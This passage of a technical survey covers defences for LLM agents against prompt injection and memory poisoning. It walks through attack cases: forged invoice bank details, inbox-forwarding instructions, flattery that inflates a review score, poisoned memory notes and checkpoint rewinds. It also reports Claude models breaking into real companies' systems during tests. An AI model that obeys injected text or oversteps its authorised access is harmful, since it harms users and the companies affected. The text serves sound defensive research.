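Many developers will not build a label-tracking interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a rule that they can apply on paper. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
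- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

If an agent processes untrusted input, can access private data or sensitive systems, and can change state or communicate externally, a person must approve its actions, or there must be some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. A spam message could contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove the untrusted input by accepting email only from trusted senders, or remove the access to private data by running the assistant on test data. The developer can also restrict what the assistant sends by allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

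Meta's rule resembles the low-water mark but is coarser, because it labels a whole session in advance, whereas FIDES updates the label after each message. Microsoft's triage agent has all three properties, so Meta's rule would require supervision even when the agent reads only trusted issues. FIDES would not restrict the agent until it read an untrusted issue.

Meta's rule is also weaker on integrity in one respect, because it allows an agent to have both A and C if it has no access to anything sensitive. Without its file tools, the triage agent would satisfy the rule but could still post the attacker's link in a comment. Biba's rule would block the comment if the developer had marked commenting as a privileged action. Meta aims only to prevent the worst consequences, and lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the harms the rule does not address.

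The configuration can change during a session. An agent may first browse the web without access to private data, then gain that access and permanently lose the ability to communicate. Like a program under the low-water mark, it loses a right because of what it has read. Meta also warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

### Label creep in a long task

Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to go through 20 public issues, correct the spelling mistakes they report in the documentation, and answer each one. Reading the first issue makes the agent's context untrusted, so the agent can no longer write files. It then opens a private configuration file to check a detail, which makes the context private as well, so it can't post comments either. Nothing it reads later will restore either permission, so it can only read for the remaining 19 issues.

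The chance of reaching this state grows with the length of the task. If one tool result in 20 contains untrusted text, and the results are independent of each other, the probability that a context is still trusted after n results is

0.95ⁿ.

After 10 results this is 60%, and after 50 it is 8%. An agent can also lower its own integrity level unnecessarily. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, the user named the channel, but the agent still listed all the channels, and the list contained untrusted text.

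Starting a fresh run for each issue would keep the private file from affecting the other 19. The agent still could not correct a spelling mistake, because each run would have to read an untrusted issue to learn what to correct. A final run that reported on all 20 issues would also have to read the other runs' notes, which are untrusted.

Hidden variables help when the agent only has to pass text along. Costa and colleagues also describe a 2024 method, which several of them helped develop. It finds the messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer can carry a less restrictive label. Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages, and labels that weaken as the framework shortens an old conversation. Labels for individual messages can be sound if the model does not see the other messages. Letting an integrity label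 recover because a conversation was shortened is riskier, since a summary can preserve an attacker's instruction, and Biba's theorem would no longer hold.

In practice, label creep often leads to repeated approval requests. If the user must approve every step after the agent reads its first untrusted issue, the user learns to approve them without checking. Microsoft acknowledges that relying on people in this way scales poorly and makes them less vigilant.

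### Misleading answers and bad decisions

All these systems check tool calls, but an attacker can also do harm through the answer the agent gives its user. A poisoned document can produce a summary that recommends the wrong supplier, and the user may then place the order themselves. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from their aims. Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as inconsequential by default, so their policy engine doesn't check it. FIDES does attach a label to the final answer, which an application could display as a warning, but the user would still have to decide whether the summary was true.

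The labels also do not prevent bad decisions by the model itself. In one AgentDojo task, a customer asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, so GPT-4o used only the amounts and dates and classified a large payment as suspicious. The context was still trusted, so the policy engine allowed the agent to change the password. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed these incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task.

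## Letting untrusted values through by certified steps

Dan, who pays invoices at the small firm in the Clark-Wilson example, asks an agent to pay the invoice in a caterer's email. The agent has to take the payee and amount from the email, but an attacker may have written part of it. The low-water mark rule blocks the payment once the agent has read the email. Hiding the email in a variable does not help, because the account number is still untrusted.

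Clark and Wilson had the same problem with orders typed into a computer. Their rule C5 admits these only through a procedure that someone has certified for every possible input. For an agent, that procedure has to be ordinary code that checks what the language model produces. The code can check an answer's type, the field it will fill or the finished task, and pass doubtful cases to a person.

### Answers too short to hold an order

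*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a quarantined model can pass four types of data to the model that acts: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the developer wrote. None of these can hold a sentence such as "forward the inbox to this address". They also make C5 manageable, because a certifier can consider both values of a yes or no, or all three names on a list of suppliers, but not every letter a supplier could write.

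Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. One arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's messages and passes on only time slots from a fixed list, so a message asking for the user's whole calendar never reaches the model that can see the calendar. Another fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on a file number and some line numbers, and a second model has to work out the repair from those. The third shops online and turns each customer review into two numbers, which rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The tested injections failed against all three agents. The scheduling and shopping agents remained useful under the restriction, but the bug fixer had to work without the description of the bug.

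A type is a weak check if it admits too many values. A whole number of unlimited length could encode a sentence, although the receiving model would have to decode it. The more practical risk is that an account number is also a whole number, and an attacker may only need the agent to use the wrong one. A payment system therefore has to restrict which sources a value may come from and which field it may fill.

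### Releasing one value for one field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that releases each outside value for a single destination. Suppose the path of a file that failed appears in a test log. Trusted code can check the path and release it for the "path" field of an edit. That release cannot be used to choose the tool, mark the edit as approved or trigger a second edit. A model may suggest the path, but only the trusted code can issue the release. The agent may still quote the rest of the log in a comment, as text that cannot authorize actions.

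Some values, such as code patches, are too complicated for a simple check. A patch has to depend on the bug report, yet it can change what a program does. The system therefore authorises the exact change, specifying the files, the version it starts from and the resulting contents. It ties that authorisation and the released fields to a single-use permission for the whole action. If anything changes after the check, the action no longer matches the permission and does not run.

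Of 400 test episodes with a coding agent, 231 ended with the task completed safely, and no unauthorised field, change or call got through. In 73 of the other 169, the system could not parse the model's output, and in 61 it found no authorisation for the change. In the remaining 35, the authorised change ran but did not complete the task. Santos-Grueiro lets the checking code decide which changes are acceptable, so someone still has to certify that code.

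*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) makes the release narrower still by tying it to a specific user, task, source, field, tool, expiry time and exact value. In its payment example, the whole task may spend up to a million cents, but a release for an amount taken from an outside document allows at most 20,000. A release for 15,000 cents does not cover 16,000, even though both are under the limit.

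They also guard against changes after approval. A payment request may name a supplier by a short alias, which another program later replaces with a bank account. If that program is faulty or compromised, it can substitute the attacker's account and still produce a valid signature. CONTINUITY accepts the replacement only with a signed entry from a trusted directory that links the alias to that account.

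CONTINUITY blocked all 2,560 attacks in its test, while the strongest partial combination of controls let 65.6% through. It also completed 300 legitimate tasks that used released outside values, and sent 200 tasks with unreleased values to a person. But the test used no language model. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, scripted the attacks from 32 kinds of fault that they defined themselves. The result confirms that the program enforces its rules, and Zheng and Yang do not present it as an estimate of real attack rates.

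A firm that knows the steps of a job in advance can be stricter. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which staff sign the whole sequence of steps beforehand. The system releases one step at a time and runs a call only if its arguments fit that step. This suits a monthly financial report, but not Dan's request if the agent has to learn from the email what to do. Weng and colleagues exclude such open-ended agents.

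### Holding back the whole task

A sequence of calls can do harm even when each call is harmless on its own. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a server failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary on Slack. Each step is routine, but together they may reveal the key.

Cordon treats the task like a database transaction. It makes file changes in a private copy and holds messages, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or message depends on. At the end it checks the task as a whole. It checks, for example, that nothing derived from a secret will go to an unauthorised destination, and that untrusted input has not led to a change in a sensitive file unless the policy allows it. If every check passes, Cordon makes the file changes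 permanent and releases the actions in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

This is close to running an integrity verification procedure before the books change. It also partly answers the workshop group's doubt that correct steps add up to a correct system, because a check on the finished task can enforce a limit that spans several steps. For Dan's request, someone would have to write a check that matches the payment and both ledger entries with an order and a delivery, and Cordon could hold all three until they passed.

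Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all of them. Stand-ins for existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favours Cordon, because its designers built the workflows around risks that span several steps, and the stand-ins only imitate the defences they represent. The average task took 26 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31 seconds when the tester approved every request and 24 when the tester refused risky ones, because refusals ended tasks early. On two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

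Once the outbox has released a payment, Cordon can record it but not reverse it. A task that must wait for an outside reply, such as an email negotiation, would have to be split into several transactions, and later checks could not undo messages already sent. Cordon also gives no guarantee for tools whose effects it cannot observe.

### Trident's three models

*Trident* combines typed answers, checks on individual fields and approval of single calls. In its running example, a manager named Jane has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and some other requests. The user tells the agent to carry out the email's requests, pay from the team account and let Jane know. An attacker has added one line with new bank details and another with a request for the list of attendees.

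The agent uses three language models with different inputs:

- The data model reads the email but has no tools.
- The planning model chooses each action but never sees untrusted text.
- The policy model writes the rules for the task and finishes before the agent reads the email.

The policy model sees only the user's request, the company's standing policy and the tool descriptions, which protects the rules from instructions injected into the email. In Progent, an earlier defence, a language model updates the rules as tool results arrive, so an injected line can cause it to loosen the rules. In Trident, an ordinary program called the reference monitor checks everything the three models produce.

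The rules come in layers. An administrator writes the root policy in advance, and neither the agent nor the user can override it. In the example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three suppliers on file. That is too broad for a single task because it would also allow a second payment requested by the attacker. The policy model sets a tighter limit for the task, allowing only one payment, plus replies to Jane and one supplier.

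The payment rule leaves the account, θ, blank because nobody knows yet which supplier sent the invoice. The administrator's template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to θ, provided that θ comes from a supplier record on file. The policy model can select this template and tighten it, for example by lowering the limit, but cannot loosen it. Before the task starts, the monitor checks that every permitted value of θ stays within the ceiling. C5 requires this kind of check, which is possible here because there are only three supplier records.

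The data model then outputs which of the three suppliers the invoice came from. The planning model looks up that supplier, and the monitor copies the account from the supplier's record into the template. The attacker's bank details never enter the template, so a payment to the attacker's account fails. An attempt to send the attendee list fails too, because the recipient is neither Jane nor the supplier's contact on file.

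The amount is less secure. The template has no trusted record to check it against, so it accepts the figure from the email up to the limit. An attacker could raise the bill to $5,000, although the money would still go to a real supplier. Dan's firm could prevent this by checking the amount against Ana's order, which already records the agreed price.

### Sixteen possible runs

The planning model has to learn something from the email, and under the low-water mark each answer would lower the model's integrity level. Trident instead deducts each answer from an influence budget, β. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits, so a yes or no uses one bit and a choice among three suppliers uses about 1.58. The planning model may also learn something from whether a query or tool call succeeded. If success could depend on hidden data, Trident deducts one bit from a feedback budget, σ. It deducts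 nothing for the amount or the text of a reply, because the planning model sees only a variable name in their place.

An observable trace is the list of what the planning model proposed, what replies it received and which calls ran. Trident's main theorem fixes the user's request, the models' random choices and the user's approval decisions, and lets the attacker write anything in the untrusted data. The attacker can then produce at most

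2^(β+σ)

different traces.

The proof treats a run as a tree that branches at each charged reply. Suppose r bits remain and the next reply has d possible values. It costs c bits, where c ≥ log₂ d, so d ≤ 2ᶜ. If each branch leads to at most 2^(r−c) endings, then together they lead to at most

d · 2^(r−c) ≤ 2ᶜ · 2^(r−c) = 2ʳ.

Working backwards from the ends of the tree gives the theorem.

With β = 3 and σ = 1, the limit is 2⁴ = 16 traces. Suppose the planning model sends the data model a query about whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three suppliers sent it. The two answers use 2.58 bits of influence, which leaves too little for another yes-or-no answer. Reporting whether the query worked uses the only bit of feedback. The query can fail or return one of 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of answers, so the attacker can produce seven traces.

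None of the seven traces includes a payment. The outcome of a payment could reveal hidden information, so reporting it would use another bit of feedback, and the monitor does not run a call when too few bits remain to report the result. The task needs σ = 2, which *Trident* uses in its version of the example. The limit then rises to 32, though the attacker can produce only ten traces: one in which the query fails, three without an invoice, and two for each supplier, one with a successful payment and one with a refused payment.

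The limit caps the number of possible traces, but even one trace may be harmful if the policy allows it. The limit also doesn't cover hidden values, so a payment of $100 and one of $5,000 leave the same trace when the amount is in a variable. Realistic tasks need much larger budgets. In Trident's tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow about 17 million traces. For the main results, the designers set the budgets too high to have any effect, and they attribute the protection to the hidden text, the policies and the user's approval.

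The designers proved the theorem in Lean for a formal model of the monitor, and separately verified parts of the working code. The proof assumes that every call goes through the monitor, that tools correctly declare what they read and change, that no attacker can write to a source marked as trusted, and that the user and the approval screen are trustworthy. It assumes nothing about the models' behavior, so even a planning model with a backdoor could not make a call that the root policy forbids.

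The root policy can have gaps, however. One attack on AgentDojo succeeded because the policy let any Slack task visit a web page. The monitor also approves calls that exceed the ceiling, without asking the user, if all their arguments are trusted. A planning model that makes a mistake with trusted values can therefore go beyond what the task requires.

### Forty-five tasks that depend on the data

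Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need untrusted data to decide what the agent does next. The Trident paper therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 43 of them, the content that carries the injection also decides part of the plan. Each task has two attacker goals, each written in four styles, such as a forged system notice or a continuation in the original author's voice. This gives 360 attacked runs, each repeated three times.

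The table gives percentages for two models, GPT-4.1 first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. A "careless" user approves every request, while a "careful" user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, careless user | Successful attacks, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2 / 58.9 | 68.1 / 12.9 | No requests |
| CaMeL | 9.8 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | No requests |
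| FIDES | 5.1 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | No requests |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6 / 75.2 | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Progent | 35.4 / 55.7 | 33.1 / 7.0 | 11.9 / 5.8 |
| Trident | 54.2 / 64.4 | 4.1 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On this benchmark, CaMeL and FIDES were nearly as secure as they are on AgentDojo, but they completed few tasks. CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything, and most of the tasks cannot be planned that way. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL refused a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. CaMeL is meant to refuse such calls, and the designers of a competing system built the benchmark to expose the drawbacks of that choice.

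FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it asked the user more often: 1.46 times per attacked run, compared with 1.18 for Trident. In 90% of the attacked runs, FIDES's planning model read text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's review was the only check. Trident still applies its root policy to calls the user has approved.

Trident does worst when the email determines which actions to take as well as their details. Of the tasks that leave only part of the plan to the data, 18 are of this kind, and Trident completed 22% to 41% of the attacked runs on them, depending on the model. When the user approved everything, most of the successful attacks came from tasks of this kind, because the attacker's request looks like one more item on the caterer's list.

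### Access triples for the invoice

Clark and Wilson's access triples show how far this kind of design separates duties. The table adapts the firm's payment system to an agent working for Dan. Carol, who used to enter invoices, now keeps the supplier records.

| Triple | Kept separate from |
|---|---|
| (Ana, place order, {orders}) | Recording deliveries and paying |
| (Ben, record delivery, {orders, deliveries}) | Ordering and paying |
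| (Carol, register supplier, {supplier records}) | Ordering and paying |
| (Policy model, select template, {task policy}) | Reading the email and proposing payments |
| (Planning model, enter invoice, {orders, invoices}) | Reading the email, but not paying |
| (Planning model, pay invoice, {orders, deliveries, invoices, supplier records, ledger}) | Reading the email and writing the policy |
| (Dan, approve exception, {held payment}) | Proposing the payment |

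The data model has no triple because it doesn't change any constrained data. Erin, the security officer, certifies the root policy and the templates, so under rule E4 she may not run the payments.

The weak point is the planning model, which both enters the invoice and pays it. In the original system, Carol entered invoices and Dan paid them. The firm could restore this separation by giving Carol her own agent to enter invoices and letting Dan's agent pay only the invoices entered that way. The agents would also need a shared limit. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two. Marking the invoice as paid prevents a double payment at Dan's firm, as it did before there were agents.

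Giving models separate roles does not make them independent. Trident's tests used the same underlying model in all three roles, so a flaw or backdoor in it would be in all three. Clark and Wilson wanted people with conflicting motives, which copies of one model don't have. Ben, who records a delivery only when the food arrives, is still the most independent control in the table.

### One approval for one payment

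Human approval can also let the system act on an untrusted value, even in cases that no rule covers. Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. If Dan responds by letting the agent make payments in general, he also permits the attacker's payment. *Trident* instead freezes the call, shows Dan every argument with its label, and lets that exact call run once. Chen and colleagues likewise tie an approval to one action, one destination and a limited time.

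This only helps if Dan reads the request. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run on ReplanInject, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of its requests showed the attacker's call, so at least 91% were safe to approve. That share would be higher in ordinary use, where most emails carry no attack. Users get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because approval is almost always the right decision.

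The requests that do matter can be hard to recognise. In the most successful attack on Trident, the injected text presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for. Dan would expect to approve a payment to the caterer, and would see one with a different account. This attack succeeded in 10% of runs when the user approved everything. Another attack split the attacker's action into eight parts to overwhelm the user with requests, but the number of requests hardly changed.

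A system can protect the user's attention by refusing some calls without asking. Trident does this for any call that breaks the root policy, so in the caterer example Dan would not see the payment to the attacker's account. Its designers estimate that at most 0.6% of the ReplanInject attacks would succeed if the user missed one in ten of the attacker's calls. They did not test real users, and someone who has approved hundreds of ordinary payments may miss more than one in ten. Wei and Xiong list the economics of approval prompts as an open problem.

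Approval also gives little separation of duty when the same person requests and approves the work. Dan can catch a payment he did not intend, but he may not be able to tell whether the caterer's damage fee is genuine. The request to approve that fee should go to someone who was at the event.

### When the data sways the judgement

An attacker may not need to change the agent's actions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. A researcher adds a sentence to a weak paper saying that leading experts consider it the best work in the field, and the agent gives the paper a higher score. The sentence contains no instruction, and every tool call is legitimate because the user asked the agent to submit a score.

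Qu and colleagues call the missing property judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the material to judge, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be added text that should make no difference to the right answer. The property requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where d ⊕ δ is the material with the text added. If the paper deserves two points out of five, it should still get two after the author has praised it.

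None of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues examined guarantees this. They say CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and the data flowing between its tools, but does not protect the agent's judgement at all. Separating the data from the decision cannot work here, because the paper is the evidence the agent has to judge. Wei and Xiong want systems to distinguish information that informs a decision from information that is a decision. The flattering sentence only informs the decision, so it would pass that test.

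Typed answers limit the damage. If the data model can return only a score from one to five, the paper cannot make the agent email the other reviewers or change its tools. Trident's data model also starts each query with an empty context, so if the agent scores each paper in a separate query, one paper cannot influence the next one's score. But these restrictions don't prevent the paper from getting a higher score, which is all the author wanted, because any score from one to five is valid.

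A budget does not prevent this either. The score uses log₂ 5 bits, about 2.3, whether or not it is deserved, and a decision to accept or reject the paper uses only one. Any budget large enough to be useful therefore allows the whole attack. *Trident* acknowledges more generally that a false answer of the right type reaches the planning model, and that one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

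Using several independent sources gives better protection. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that takes the median of its review scores. With nine reviews, four planted ones cannot push the median above the highest honest score or below the lowest, but five can. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews of a product are free of injections, an assumption that fails if a seller writes most of them. The method also doesn't help with a submitted paper, because all the evidence comes from an author who wants it accepted.

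The property is hard to apply because someone has to decide which text should not affect the outcome. Praise from unnamed experts clearly should not, but a mention of a prize might reasonably affect a shopping decision. Qu and colleagues admit that judgement is harder to formalise than tool calls, and they propose no mechanism to enforce the property. A developer could add known kinds of flattery to old papers and compare the scores, but this would measure the problem only for those kinds.

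When a trusted record exists, the designer can replace the judgement with a comparison against that record. Even a persuasive letter from the caterer cannot add a delivery to Ben's records. No such record exists for the quality of a new scientific paper, so the agent's score should remain unconstrained data that an editor weighs after reading the paper.

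## Keeping labels on what an agent remembers

Restarting an agent that keeps no notes between runs restores its integrity level, because the new run has not yet read anything untrusted. If an agent does keep notes, it may read a hostile page in one session, save a note about it in its own words, and treat that note as its own work in a later session. Biba's theorem covers the whole path from the page to the note to a payment only if the note has a label. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that label-tracking systems such as CaMeL and FIDES either treat stored memory as trusted or leave it out of scope.

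### One note, two sessions

Suppose Dan asks his agent to find out how a caterer takes payment, and the agent finds a forged page with the attacker's account number, 5512. The table shows what happens to that number over two sessions, first in a system that treats the agent's notes as trusted and then in one that gives each note the lowest level among its sources.

| Step | Notes count as trusted | Notes keep their origin |
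|---|---|---|
| Session 1: Dan asks how the caterer takes payment | Request: 3 | Request: 3 |
| The agent reads the forged page | Page: 1 | Page: 1 |
| The agent saves "The caterer's account is 5512" | Note: 3 | Note: 1 |
| Session 2, three weeks later: Dan asks the agent to pay the caterer | Request: 3 | Request: 3 |
| The agent recalls the note | Account number: 3 | Account number: 1 |
| The agent tries to pay account 5512 | Allowed | Refused |

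A low-water mark within each session does not protect the first system. The agent drops to level 1 in session 1, when it has no payments to make, but starts session 2 at level 3. Filtering the note by its wording would not help either, because the note contains an account number and no suspicious instruction.

Notes can also gain authority without an attacker. In tests described in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), agents kept a record of what they were allowed to do. A permission that no one had granted appeared in 0.5% of the records when nobody restated the permissions, and in 17.5% after two restatements that had no authority to change them.

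### Three ways to lose an origin

In June 2026 Yedidel Louck of Ariel University proposed a system called TMA-NM in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. Louck describes three ways untrusted text can come to look trustworthy. The agent may summarise it and drop the record of its source. A trusted tool may repeat it, as when a company's search program returns a document an outsider uploaded. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the sources seem to agree.

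Let D(x) be the level that a defence gives to a memory item x, and let τ be any sequence of these three operations. Louck calls a defence non-malleable if, for every x and τ,

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x).

TMA-NM records an item's origin when the agent saves it, based on the channel it came through. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted, even if the new wording looks harmless. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted, so the monitor does not need to inspect the tool's internals. These rules apply Biba's idea of inherited low integrity to the agent's notes. TMA-NM takes its name from the nonmalleable information flow rule of Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, which Louck adapted to agent memory.

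### What the computer checked

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system changes step by step, and used a program called TLC to examine every state it could reach. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two trusted parties to raise an item. Louck calls the result a separation theorem:

- If a defence judges an item by its content, or by a derivation record that rewriting can break, an attack can succeed. TLC found one with three steps: save an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
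- If the system does not record the origin at the moment of saving, an attack can succeed.
- If the system does record it then, and raises items only through two independent trusted parties or a fresh user approval, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

A real agent may have thousands of notes, so to cover larger systems Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. TLC confirmed that the condition is preserved in the small model, starting from every state that meets it, including states the system could never reach. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of notes and sessions because, for example, saving a note only fills an empty slot and paraphrasing changes only fields that the check ignores. The argument is plausible, but Louck leaves a fully mechanised proof to future work.

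Louck accepts that a system tracking derivation would be safe if it tied its records firmly to origin, but counts such a system as a form of TMA-NM. The first part of the theorem therefore rules out only reconstructing the origin afterwards, not careful record-keeping. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this with experiments. Filtering notes by source failed once a summary had dropped the source's authority. Keeping a readable remark about the source in the note also failed, unless something checked the remark before the agent acted.

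### Two vouchers or one approval

Before a consequential action, TMA-NM follows these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the payee.
2. If no untrusted memory item led to that value, allow the action.
3. Otherwise, count the independent trusted parties that vouch for the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, if the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow it.
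5. Otherwise, refuse.

Account 5512 fails at step 3 because neither Carol's supplier records nor the bank's confirmation service lists it. Requiring both sources to list an account applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. Step 4 resembles an access triple limited to one transaction, since the approval specifies the tool, the value and the amount and works only once.

Louck tested TMA-NM on eight models, most released in 2025, from six companies. The table gives percentages. "Origin lost" is the average for the three methods of disguise, and the last column covers legitimate actions based on untrusted text that nobody has vouched for.

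| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with origin lost | Vouched-for actions allowed | Unvouched actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracking labels in one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Louck built this benchmark and wrote the stand-ins for the other defences. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats retrieved memory as clean, so it was bound to fail. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival design in *PerMIT*, point out that this result does not show that every version of those systems would fail. Louck also reproduced four attacks published by other researchers. They succeeded in 38% of runs against an undefended agent and in none of 1,152 runs against TMA-NM. When TMA-NM did not record origins,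 attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When it lacked the rule for raising items, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 77% of its tasks instead of 96%.

All of these guarantees assume that the system labels each origin correctly. In testing, a false endorsement from one trusted party under the attacker's control was not enough for an attack to succeed, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent parties. The two-party rule also gives no protection if a compromised tool supplies the false account number itself, because the check at step 2 then finds no untrusted item and allows the payment.

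### Who may raise a label

Three designs from October 2026 give this power to the user, each with different limits.

In PerMIT, the model that plans the agent's actions receives a placeholder instead of untrusted memory, much like a FIDES variable. Before the agent uses a hidden value, a gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the tool that will receive it. If the user accepts, PerMIT makes a trusted copy for that tool and leaves the original untrusted. The agent can reuse the copy with the same tool without another approval. This spares Dan repeated requests that he might start approving without reading. But the approval does not cover the purpose or the rest of the payment, so an account he approved for the caterer could later receive money meant for the florist. TMA-NM's single-use approval prevents this, but Dan would have to answer more requests.

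Jiang and colleagues proved that hidden text cannot influence the agent except through what the gate displays. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that begin in the same visible state with the same user messages and random choices, but have different text in untrusted memory. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate showed and what the user decided, and let B be everything the agent did. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

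The proof, checked in Lean, covers a single user and runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's bounded model. The theorem does not show that the user decides correctly.

PerMIT also lets users pool their approvals, so an item becomes available to everyone after ten endorsements. Suppose an attacker controls two accounts and each honest reviewer misses 40% of poisoned items. To get a poisoned item approved, the attacker then needs eight honest reviewers to miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. Disputed items go to a panel, which raises the limit on the attacker's chance of success to about 0.9% per attempt. The risk grows if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In live trials with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections gained community approval, but a single family of models did all the reviewing in each trial, so separation of duty was weak.

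ClawMMU (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest of the three. It applies the low-water mark to memory and treats the model itself as an input of the lowest integrity level, because injected text can steer what a model writes. Everything the model writes therefore starts at that level, even a summary of Dan's own messages, and only the memory's owner can raise its level.

SAFE-Mem grades what a statement may be used for. Its five grades run from a description, which only reports what a source claimed, through attributes, preferences and rules to permissions. Each stored statement has a kind, κ, and a limit set by its source, α, and its effective level is

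λ = min(κ, α).

Web pages and emails can supply only descriptions. The agent could therefore use the note about account 5512 to answer "What did that page give as the caterer's account?" but not to choose the payee for a payment. A user can raise a statement's label by explicitly asking the agent to remember it, but only as far as the request warrants, so asking it to remember a preference cannot create a permission.

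SAFE-Mem relies on a language model to decide which kind of statement each request needs. The model reads only the user's request, which an attacker cannot alter. When GPT-5.6-terra was used, its decisions about whether a request needed more than a description matched human labels 94% of the time.

### Restoring an old memory

Agents can return to a saved checkpoint after a crash or when a user rewinds a session. This may also restore a permission that somebody has since used or withdrawn. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an employee who obtains a single-use approval, uses it, and then rewinds the agent to just before that use. The agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. In a separate test of crashes, all ten restores made the agent repeat an action it had already completed. A single-use approval like TMA-NM's is therefore safe only if the record of its use is stored outside the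 restored state.

ClawMMU gives each source a counter that rises when the source is withdrawn. Suppose the forged page's counter is 0 when the agent saves its note, and the note records that number. When Dan later reports the forgery, the counter rises to 1. Any memory built on the page now has an outdated number, so the system stops relying on its stored label. ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside the checkpoints, so restoring last week's memory does not make the note valid again. PerMIT and SAFE-Mem store an approval with the memory it covers. Unless the surrounding system keeps its own record, restoring a backup from before Dan changed his mind would presumably bring back both the memory and the approval.

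*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll memory back.

### How much useful memory survives

Li and colleagues tested TMA-NM and SAFE-Mem with four models on MPBench, a public collection of memory attacks and harmless requests. The recall column gives the percentage of things users asked the agent to remember that it could later use.

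| System | Successful attacks (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.9 to 49.8 | 71.5 to 79.5 |
| TMA-NM, withholding all outside material | 0.5 to 2.7 | 2.0 to 9.6 |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5 to 6.2 | 83.1 to 86.3 |

TMA-NM's recall differs sharply from the 100% in Louck's table because the two tests measure different things. Louck counted actions and allowed untrusted memory to inform answers. MPBench also counts an answer that endorses the attacker's claim as a successful attack. The version of TMA-NM in the table blocks such answers by withholding everything derived from outside text, including much that users wanted to keep. When Li and colleagues restricted only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's description, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. TMA-NM thus protects payments well, but it can protect answers too only by withholding most of what the agent read.

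In a store of patient records shared by several users, TMA-NM removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, and SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted queries about the wrong patient for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of those queries before they ran.

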